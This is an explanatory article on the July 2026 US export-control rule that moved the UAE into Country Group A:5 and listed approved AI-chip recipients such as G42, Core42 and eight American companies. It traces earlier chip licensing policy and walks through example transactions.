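# The July 2026 US rule easing exports of AI chips and other advanced technology to the United Arab Emirates

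## What changed in July 2026, and how do US export controls work?

On July 10, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) through a final rule that took effect the same day. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and some military ones. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published the rule on July 14 as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (91 FR 43034). The rule made three changes. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which list countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favorable treatment BIS offers. It also created Supplement No. 8, a list of organizations in the UAE that may receive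 advanced AI chips without a license, use a broad standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), or both.

Only UAE government agencies, eight named American companies and their subsidiaries, and two Abu Dhabi firms, G42 and Core42, can receive AI chips license-free. A private company in Dubai that is not listed in Supplement No. 8 needed a license for an advanced AI chip on July 9 and still needed one on July 11. Some early press coverage mistakenly took the UAE's addition to A:5 to mean that the whole country could now buy AI chips without a license. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected that reading on the day of publication in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), and the text of the rule supports the correction.

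### Which goods the Commerce Department controls

The State and Commerce departments handle most US export controls. State licenses most weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. Its International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply to everything on the US Munitions List, according to Mondaq's *Overview & Structure of U.S. Export Controls*. Commerce administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover ordinary commercial goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications, and what Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* called "less sensitive military items".

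BIS can amend only its own regulations, so when it announced in July that it was easing exports of "military items" to the UAE, it meant the less sensitive ones that the Commerce Department controls. Fighter aircraft and air-defense missiles still need the State Department's approval.

The EAR apply not only when goods leave the United States, but also when someone ships them from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or transfers them within a foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). An American-made server in Abu Dhabi therefore remains under BIS's jurisdiction, and its owner may need a license to sell it to another company in the UAE. The rules extend this far mainly to prevent diversion, the movement of an item to an unauthorized user or country.

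### Four questions that decide whether an export needs a license

Most American exports need no license. Exporters determine whether they need one by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) described the first two questions as the baseline in its guidance for exporters. The other two can add a license requirement where the baseline has none.

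An exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, a catalogue kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry has a five-character code called the Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter separates equipment (A) from software (D) and technical know-how (E). Goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classified as EAR99. The code also indicates why the United States controls the item. A long-range drone may be controlled for "missile technology", while AI chips are controlled for "regional stability", which covers goods that could shift a military balance.

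For most items, the exporter next checks a table called the Commerce Country Chart. A mark in the cell for the item's reason for control and its final destination country means that the export needs a license.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on who receives it. The US government publishes a screening list of people and companies that may not receive American goods, or may receive them only under license, even when the item and the destination country would not otherwise require one. For AI chips, BIS wrote in the Federal Register notice that it also enforces the license requirement against companies with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company itself operates. A Chinese firm's branch in Paris would therefore need a license for chips that a French firm there could buy without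 one. The UAE rule repeatedly uses two terms for recipients. The "ultimate consignee" is the party that finally receives an item abroad, and the "end user" is the party that uses it. They are often the same company, but the exporter has to check both.

The last factor is how the item will be used. Until July, the UAE was in D:4, so even an item with no other restriction could need a license if the buyer intended it for a rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometers or more. That restriction ended when the UAE left D:4. Other limits on users and uses remain in part 744 of the EAR, and a listing on Supplement No. 8 does not override them. An approved company would still need a license if it planned to put its chips to a prohibited use.

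### A license, a license exception and no license at all

If the four questions show that an export needs a license, the exporter can apply to BIS, which reviews the transaction and may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Companies planning a data center are keen to avoid this process because it takes time and the outcome is uncertain.

A license exception lets an exporter proceed without applying for a license. The license requirement still exists, but anyone who meets the conditions published in the EAR has standing permission to export. The exporter decides whether the transaction qualifies and is responsible if that decision is wrong. STA is among the broadest of these exceptions. According to Squire Patton Boggs, an exporter using it for a shipment to the UAE must confirm that the ultimate consignee and every end user are on Supplement No. 8 with the right kind of approval, obtain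 the acknowledgements STA requires, keep records, and file the shipment in the government's electronic export system.

In the remaining case, the regulation does not require a license for the transaction, so the exporter does not need to apply for one or claim an exception. This applies to exports of AI chips to approved recipients in the UAE.

The BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), uses "license-free" both for goods exported under license exception STA and for AI chips that need neither a license nor an exception. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) distinguishes the two. G42 and Core42 have approval for chips but not for STA. G42 can therefore receive an AI server without a license, but it cannot use STA to import thermal cameras to guard the building. The eight American companies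 have both approvals, so they can import the server without a license and use STA for the cameras.

BIS estimated that the newly available exceptions would save about 50 license applications a year. At roughly half an hour each, it put the total saving at 25 hours, or $950. Federal law requires this paperwork estimate, but it is a poor guide to the rule's importance. One license can cover a very large order, and BIS tied the estimate to license exceptions, so it does not measure how many chips will now move without a license.

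### What a Country Group does

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, some with numbered columns, and a country can belong to several groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts most of the world in Group B, where exports of less sensitive or low-value goods can qualify for a number of exceptions. Group A contains the countries that the United States trusts most with controlled technology. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, with a column for each: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology, and US arms embargoes. Group E contains the countries under the heaviest restrictions, including Iran and North Korea.

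| Country Group | What it stands for | UAE before July 10, 2026 | UAE from July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Most favorable access to license exceptions, including STA | Not a member | Member, with STA only for recipients on Supplement No. 8 |
| B | Exceptions for many less sensitive or low-value goods | Member | Member |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological weapons concerns | Member | Removed |
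| D:4 | Missile concerns | Member | Removed |
| D:5 | US arms embargo (includes China) | Not a member | Not a member |

Before the rule, the UAE's place in Group B gave it access to several license exceptions, but its place in D:3 and D:4 removed many of them for anything with a chemical, biological or missile connection. BIS gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to display a drone under missile-technology controls at a defense trade show in the UAE. An exception covers such temporary exports, but the UAE's D:4 membership ruled it out, so the manufacturer had to apply for a license.

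For most goods, moving a country to a different group changes only how exporters can satisfy the license requirement, which stays in place. Arnold & Porter stressed in *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) that the UAE's departure from D:3 and D:4 removed none of the license requirements that come from the Commerce Control List. The drone in BIS's example still needs authorization, but its maker can now use the exception to get it.

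For AI chips, by contrast, the Country Groups help determine whether a license is required at all, which is probably where the misreading began. In July 2026, BIS was enforcing its chip controls on destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have removed the license requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country. BIS prevented this in the same rule by naming the UAE in one of the chip provisions, stating that it would continue to enforce the other there, and exempting only the recipients listed in Supplement No. 8.

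Reuters reported that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes (*US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, Gulf Times, 2026). These are four agreements through which governments coordinate export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The other A:5 members are NATO countries and other allies. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

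For most A:5 countries, the United States trusts the government and its export control system. In the UAE, BIS vets each recipient individually, and Squire Patton Boggs concluded that the list of approved entities matters more than A:5 status. The firm told clients that an unlisted company "gains nothing from the reclassification", which is true for STA and for chips but slightly overstates the case for the rule as a whole. The exceptions that reopened when the UAE left D:3 and D:4, such as the one for temporary exports, do not depend on Supplement No. 8, so an unlisted trade-show organizer in Dubai still benefits.

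All of this rests on regulation, which BIS can revise quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments before a rule takes effect, and the UAE rule took effect the day it was first made public. BIS has already revised the chip controls once since then. Its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, added a license requirement for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power over a network to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

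### The Emirati companies and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42, whose legal name is Group 42 Holding Ltd, is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi. Its cloud subsidiary, Core42, sells computing power to other organizations. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies that BIS put on Supplement No. 8 in July, and their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. These ties to the state would not have been enough to get the company chips under the rule. The approval for UAE government agencies includes the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces but excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees, so an Emirati company needs its own entry.

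MGX, a state-backed investment firm headquartered in the UAE, appears in one sentence of the rule. In it, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, highlighted the sentence on the day of the announcement. Exporters still have to apply for a license, and BIS still has to decide whether to grant it. BIS did not explain what counts as "involving" MGX, which could mean a purchase by the firm itself or, on a looser reading, a project in which it has only invested.

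## How did the UAE get American AI chips before July 2026?

From November 17, 2023 until July 10, 2026, an exporter needed a BIS license to send advanced AI chips to almost any buyer in the UAE. The requirement barely changed in that time, but the US government repeatedly changed its position on how many chips to license. The Biden administration wrote a rule with a cap of roughly 50,000 chips over three years and larger amounts for buyers that passed a security review. The Trump administration dropped the cap before anyone had to comply with it, and was soon discussing 500,000 chips a year.

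### How a missile list came to cover AI chips

When BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, its target was China. In August 2023, Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, disclosed that the government had told it of a new license requirement for some of its A100 and H100 chips when sold to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Fox Business noted in *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips* that Nvidia did not name the countries, so exports to the UAE may have needed licenses a few months before a general rule required them.

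BIS issued that rule in October 2023 as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it took effect on November 17. It extended the chip license requirement from China to all destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS reused existing country lists, and the rule covered the UAE because it was in D:4, a list concerned with rockets and drones, and in neither of the A groups. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, used the UAE as its example of a newly covered country and said the added countries posed a heightened risk of diversion to China.

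Under the same rule, BIS officials were to presume approval of applications for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau, and to presume denial for any buyer headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in those places. In principle, an Emirati company with no Chinese parent could expect approval. But the presumption was only a starting point for the review, and it didn't guarantee approval by a particular date or for a particular quantity.

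The Biden administration supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with the Emirati company G42 while tightening chip export rules, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, after G42 had removed equipment made by China's Huawei.

### The cap in the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration replaced this arrangement with a worldwide one. BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The rule required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers, each with its own ways of meeting the requirement.

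The first tier consisted of eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips without a numerical limit. The third tier consisted of China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, for which officials would deny export licenses by default. All other countries were in the second tier. *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, listed the UAE there alongside Israel, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia.

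BIS capped each second-tier country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so one powerful chip uses more of the cap than several weak ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converted the cap to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, and denial after that (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*).

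The UAE could have received far more than 50,000 chips, however, because several kinds of purchase did not count toward the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set them out:

- A single buyer could receive up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. Hogan Lovells noted that this was a yearly allowance.
- A company from a second-tier country that met BIS's security standards could apply to become a "National Verified End User" and buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. G42 could have applied.
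- A company from the United States or another first-tier country could win a similar status and place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one second-tier country. Microsoft could have built in Abu Dhabi this way.

A government could also double its country's cap to 100,000 by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. BIS confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it would count verified companies' chips separately from the national total, so in the UAE the rule would mainly have limited buyers that did not go through BIS's security vetting.

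### A rule that Washington stopped enforcing but did not repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told its enforcement officials not to. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised to replace the rule.

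Buyers in the UAE still needed licenses after this, because BIS went back to enforcing the 2023 country list and the UAE was still in D:4. But officials no longer had to cap the number of chips they licensed for the UAE, and that discretion made the negotiations of the same week possible.

BIS never issued the replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026.

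On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce's blanket decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that its press release was only a first step toward repeal. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, and wrote that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. GAO's decision seems to have had little practical result, since less than three weeks later BIS described its non-enforcement policy as continuing.

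The worldwide license requirement for AI chips is still in the regulations, so BIS had to state in the UAE rule, published in the Federal Register, that it "is only enforcing" the requirement for certain destinations and companies.

### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after the announcement, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a data center campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, starting with a 1-gigawatt first phase. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The campus was to build on a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and G42 would lead the companies involved.

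The figure of 500,000 chips a year came from press reports. On May 13, 2025, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a deal to let the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips each year through 2027 (*US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, carried by Fortune). Its anonymous sources warned that the terms could still change. Reuters then described a preliminary agreement in Karen Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. Two sources told Reuters that the arrangement would start in 2025 and run at least through 2027, possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, and American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest.

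The press came to describe the figure of 500,000 chips as more settled than it was. In May 2025 it was part of a draft. Later, Middle East Eye wrote of an "original agreement signed" that envisioned up to 500,000 chips, and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* described a partnership "permitting" that many. The governments did conclude a framework, which BIS cited in July 2026 as a basis for the UAE rule. But BIS gave no yearly number when it cited the framework, and neither did Commerce when it authorized chips for G42 in November 2025. The safest reading is that 500,000 was a negotiating figure, or at most an upper limit, and not permission for any exporter to ship chips.

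The partnership foreshadowed the July 2026 rule in one respect. A source familiar with the UAE's plans told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities" would have access to the chips they needed, and the rule lists such entities in Supplement No. 8.

### What Washington wanted before it shipped chips

The UAE was still in D:4, so the partnership could deliver chips only through BIS licenses. Three weeks after the ceremony, Reuters reported that the campus deal was still far from final, according to a headline cited in Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. Middle East Eye attributed later setbacks to some US officials' concerns about the UAE's ties to China.

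The administration wanted to keep the chips from being diverted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a May news release that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees", but BIS and the companies were still discussing requirements six months later.

The draft deal would also have required G42 to build a matching data center in the United States for every one it built in the UAE, according to a summary of the Reuters reporting in GuruFocus' *Nvidia (NVDA) Set to Export 500,000 AI Chips Annually to UAE*. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, used softer language in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), writing that the partnership included "dual investments" in both countries. These investments were in addition to a much broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy.

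It is harder to tell how much the investment condition, rather than worries about China, slowed the licenses. When Commerce finally approved chips for G42, the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) credited "sustained engagement between both governments" and listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip factories. That suggests the UAE saw the approval and the investments as connected, but it does not establish that the approval depended on the investments.

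### The licenses of late 2025

BIS began issuing licenses in the autumn of 2025. Middle East Eye, citing Bloomberg, reported that the agency had approved exports of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to the UAE, where OpenAI planned to operate a large data center.

On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which were among the most powerful AI chips on the market. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* also gave Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, permission to buy the same amount. Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. It did not list the requirements, and wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been unsettled at the time. G42 told the press that it was moving "from planning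 into execution", as Anupam Varma reported in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

The various figures for the UAE use different units and have different legal standing:

| Source of the figure | Number of chips | Period | Status by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country cap | About 50,000 H100 equivalents | 2025–2027 | Never enforced |
| Diffusion Rule, one verified national company | Up to 320,000 advanced chips | Two years | Never enforced |
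| May 2025 draft deal, whole country | 500,000 of the most advanced chips | Each year to at least 2027 | Reported by anonymous sources |
| May 2025 draft deal, G42's share | 100,000 of the most advanced chips | Each year to at least 2027 | Reported by anonymous sources |
| November 2025 authorization for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Not stated | Authorized, with conditions |

The November authorization amounts to 35% of the chips G42 would have received in a single year under the draft deal, and 7% of the yearly total for the country. The 7% comparison is slightly misleading, because American companies were to receive four fifths of that total under their own licenses. The draft deal was also to start in 2025, so G42 might have expected as many as 200,000 chips by the end of 2026.

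The same authorization looks large compared with the Diffusion Rule's country cap. Bloomberg estimated that G42's purchases over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. If that refers to 300,000 chips over three years, each new chip was equivalent to roughly three to five H100s. At that rate, the 35,000 chips were equivalent to about 115,000 to 175,000 H100s, or two to three and a half times the cap the Biden administration had set for the whole country. They would still have fitted within the allowance for a single verified company.

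The true amount could be twice as high. Nvidia's GB300 is a module that joins two AI processors to one general-purpose processor, and Commerce did not say whether it was counting modules or individual AI processors.

It is unclear how many of the 35,000 chips had reached Abu Dhabi by July. TNW reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of computing capacity online at Stargate, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus. Xiao was describing a plan and did not give a number of chips. TNW mentions no further license for G42 between the November authorization and the July rule.

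### Chinese companies outside China

The 2023 controls also required licenses for exports to companies from Macau and D:5 countries, wherever those companies operated. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide provision. When BIS stopped enforcing that provision in May 2025, exporters could not easily tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

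Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought advanced Nvidia chips through their foreign subsidiaries without the required licenses, according to Reuters reporting that Cris Tolomia summarized in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026). A single anonymous source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter.

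On May 31, 2026, BIS explained in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement dated from November 2023, so the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never suspended it. Genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the regulations did not have to switch off or give up chips they already had. In June, BIS added *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other equipment containing the chips.

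The guidance changed little in the UAE, because every buyer there already needed a license. Having a Chinese parent company mattered when BIS decided whether to grant one. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, had kept the presumption of denial for foreign units of Chinese companies.

Just before the UAE rule, BIS was therefore enforcing the license requirement for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. Everywhere else, it enforced the requirement only for companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Malaysia was in none of those three D groups, so a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur could buy the chips without a license, but a Chinese-owned company there could not. Both companies would have needed a license in Abu Dhabi.

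## Who can now receive AI chips in the UAE without a license?

Supplement No. 8 lists ten companies and the UAE's government agencies. Any other buyer in the UAE still needs a license from BIS for advanced AI chips. The supplement doesn't limit how many chips the listed recipients can receive, and it sets no security or reporting conditions. G42's November 2025 authorization had both. If the companies gave BIS separate commitments, the rule does not include them.

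### How BIS kept the license requirement for everyone else

In July 2026, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR set out the license requirement for AI chips in two paragraphs. Paragraph (A) covered the more powerful chips (3A090.a) and the servers containing them, and paragraph (B) covered less powerful ones (3A090.b). Both also applied to related software and technology, and to ".z" items, which are chips and servers that the Commerce Control List classifies elsewhere because of another feature, such as encryption, but that perform well enough to count as AI hardware.

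The two paragraphs applied to different countries. The June 2026 text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, required a license to send the more powerful chips anywhere in the world. This was the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was not enforced. For the less powerful chips, exporters needed a license only for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6.

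Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have automatically ended the license requirement for the less powerful chips. Even if BIS had left the country in D:4, membership of A:5 would have been enough to take it out of paragraph (B). The more powerful chips would still have formally needed a license, but BIS was enforcing that requirement only for the same countries and for companies from Macau or a D:5 country, so in practice an ordinary buyer in Dubai would not have needed one.

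BIS closed the gap in two ways. For the less powerful chips, it rewrote paragraph (B) to name the UAE alongside the three D groups and made a matching change to 17 entries on the Commerce Control List. It then added an exemption at the end of paragraph (B) for shipments in which "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are listed in Supplement No. 8 with approval for the items.

BIS did not amend paragraph (A), which covers the more powerful chips that matter most for training AI models. Instead, it wrote in the introduction to the rule that it would continue to enforce the paragraph for the UAE, except for approved recipients. Covington concluded that BIS apparently meant the same exemption to apply to both kinds of chip, since Supplement No. 8 refers to both paragraphs, and that is surely right. Still, on a literal reading of paragraph (A), an exporter needed a license to ship Nvidia's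 best chips to G42 on July 11. The exporter's protection was BIS's published statement that it would not insist on a license, together with G42's entry in the supplement. The practical risk seems small, because BIS would have had to punish a company for doing what BIS had just announced it could do.

This wording dates from July, before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of its rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reported that BIS restored the older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 at the same time. In its summary of the November rule, BIS mentioned no change to the UAE exemption or to Supplement No. 8.

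### Who is on the list

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA for other goods | How far the entry extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, and the agencies' contractors and grantees |
| Group 42 Holding Ltd (G42) | Yes, until April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts | No | Includes G42 Cloud Technology LLC |
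| Core42 Technology Projects LLC (Core42) | Yes, until April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts | No | Names no other company |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |

BIS had added no companies by late August. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the regulation checked on August 26, has the same entries as the July rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) listed the same two Emirati and eight American companies that month. BIS appears to have added none between then and early December.

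The most notable omissions from the list are two Emirati companies, the investment firm MGX and the G42-affiliated data center operator Khazna Data Centers. The UAE's state-owned corporations are also excluded unless BIS lists them by name. Without that exclusion, the entry for government agencies could cover many of the country's largest companies, because the state owns them.

BIS didn't define "government agencies" in the supplement, though, and the UAE is a federation of seven emirates with their own governments. A federal ministry clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether Dubai's police force or Abu Dhabi's health department is an agency "of the UAE". An exporter with an order from such a body would be wise to ask BIS first.

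American companies also have to be on the list to receive chips without a license, and Nvidia, Cisco and the AI company Anthropic are not on it. Nvidia can sell chips in the UAE without being listed, because BIS vets the recipients, but it would need a license to install its own servers there. The November rule, which imposed a new license requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, is more generous to American companies. It exempts any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company that is not in Supplement No. 8 could therefore find it easier to receive chips in Kuala Lumpur than in Abu Dhabi, even though the UAE, unlike Malaysia, is in the most favored Country Group.

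### The ultimate consignee and every end user must be listed

A sale of AI chips can involve several companies abroad, and only some of them have to be on the list. BIS defines their roles in the part of the EAR on license applications:

- The purchaser agrees to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee.
- An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that takes possession of the item in order to get it to the ultimate consignee.
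- The ultimate consignee cannot be a forwarding agent or other intermediary.
- The end user must both receive the item and use it.

An exporter can ship without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are listed in Supplement No. 8. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* mentions only the end user, so an exporter who relied on it could ship to an unlisted consignee and break the rules.

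The purchaser and any intermediate consignee can be unlisted. BIS wrote this in the supplement only for shipments under STA, but the same should hold for the chip exemption, which depends only on the ultimate consignee and the end users. An unlisted leasing company could therefore pay for servers that go straight to Oracle.

The approval must also cover the authorization the exporter is using. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advised exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* to check that each party has approval "for the specific authorization claimed". G42, for example, has approval for chips but not for goods shipped under STA.

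Exporters have to check again whether they need a license each time chips change hands inside the UAE. If Oracle imports servers without a license and sells them three years later to an unlisted company in Sharjah, it needs a license for the sale. The exemption also applies only within the UAE, so G42 can't use its listing to forward chips to a data center in Saudi Arabia or receive them there.

Cloud customers probably do not have to be on the list. BIS's definition of an end user requires both receiving and using the chips, and a hospital that rents computing power from Core42 uses them in the everyday sense but never receives them. BIS also approved several companies whose business is renting out computing power, and they could hardly operate if every customer needed an entry. The November rule supports this reading, since BIS would have had less reason to write a separate requirement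 for remote access if remote customers already counted as end users.

BIS did not discuss in the July rule when a customer that leases servers counts as having received the chips, so the status of some arrangements is unclear. A customer with enough control over the servers has arguably received the chips, for example if it leases whole racks for its exclusive use and sends its own engineers into the building to run them.

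### What an approved recipient still cannot do

Approval "does not overcome" the limits on users and uses in part 744 of the EAR, as BIS wrote in the Federal Register.

One of these limits applies to AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under a policy that BIS announced on May 13, 2025, an exporter may need a license if it knows or has reason to know that a buyer will use the chips to train such a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Core42's approval would not exempt the exporter. Covington advised sellers to investigate their customers' plans before shipping.

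According to Morrison Foerster, the November restriction on data centers that serve Chinese companies is also in part 744. Approved recipients should therefore have to comply with it, even though they were approved earlier.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) preserved part 744 in July, that part no longer contained the license requirement for the most powerful chips that applied to companies with Chinese owners. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to § 742.6, as BIS noted in its May 2026 guidance. This appears to have had no practical effect, because a Chinese-owned end user in Abu Dhabi would not be on Supplement No. 8, so the shipment would not qualify for the exemption.

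Some general prohibitions also apply regardless of any listing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) highlights General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing in a controlled item when they know that someone has violated the export rules with it or is about to. Being aware of a "high probability" of a violation counts as knowing. A shipping company could be liable for carrying servers from an approved recipient to a warehouse if it had good reason to think they would go on to China.

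Exporters to the UAE may soon have to check more closely who owns the other companies in a deal. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that would extend some of its restrictions on named companies to their affiliates, and then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, after which the rule could take effect.

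### Four transactions

If a Microsoft subsidiary buys chips for a data center it owns in Abu Dhabi, takes delivery there and runs the chips itself, the seller needs no license, provided that nothing in part 744 applies. The subsidiary is the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user, and Microsoft's entry covers its subsidiaries.

It is hard to tell which companies count as subsidiaries, because BIS gave no ownership percentage in the supplement. A company that Microsoft wholly owns counts, but a joint venture in which Microsoft and an Emirati investor each hold half might not. BIS also wrote of "UAE-based subsidiaries" in parts of the rule's introduction, but simply of "subsidiaries" in the supplement. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* took the approval to cover subsidiaries generally, including those based in the UAE. That seems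 the better reading, because the supplement is the binding text. Under that reading, an Irish subsidiary of Microsoft that received chips in Abu Dhabi would qualify.

**G42 buys chips for OpenAI to use.** G42 installs the chips in its own building, and OpenAI runs its models on them. The sale needs no license because both companies have approval for chips. An exporter may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is an end user or only a remote customer of G42's, but the sale is license-free in both cases.

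It would matter if a different company took delivery. Partners in large construction projects often set up a new company to own the assets, and that company would not itself be on the list. If OpenAI controlled it, it could qualify as an OpenAI subsidiary. If G42 controlled it, the exporter would face the same problem as with Khazna. The answer will also change once G42's approval expires, because OpenAI's entry alone will not be enough for a shipment on which G42 is the ultimate consignee.

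Khazna is not on the list. If it takes delivery of chips for G42 and is the ultimate consignee, the seller needs a license, even though G42 is approved and will use the chips.

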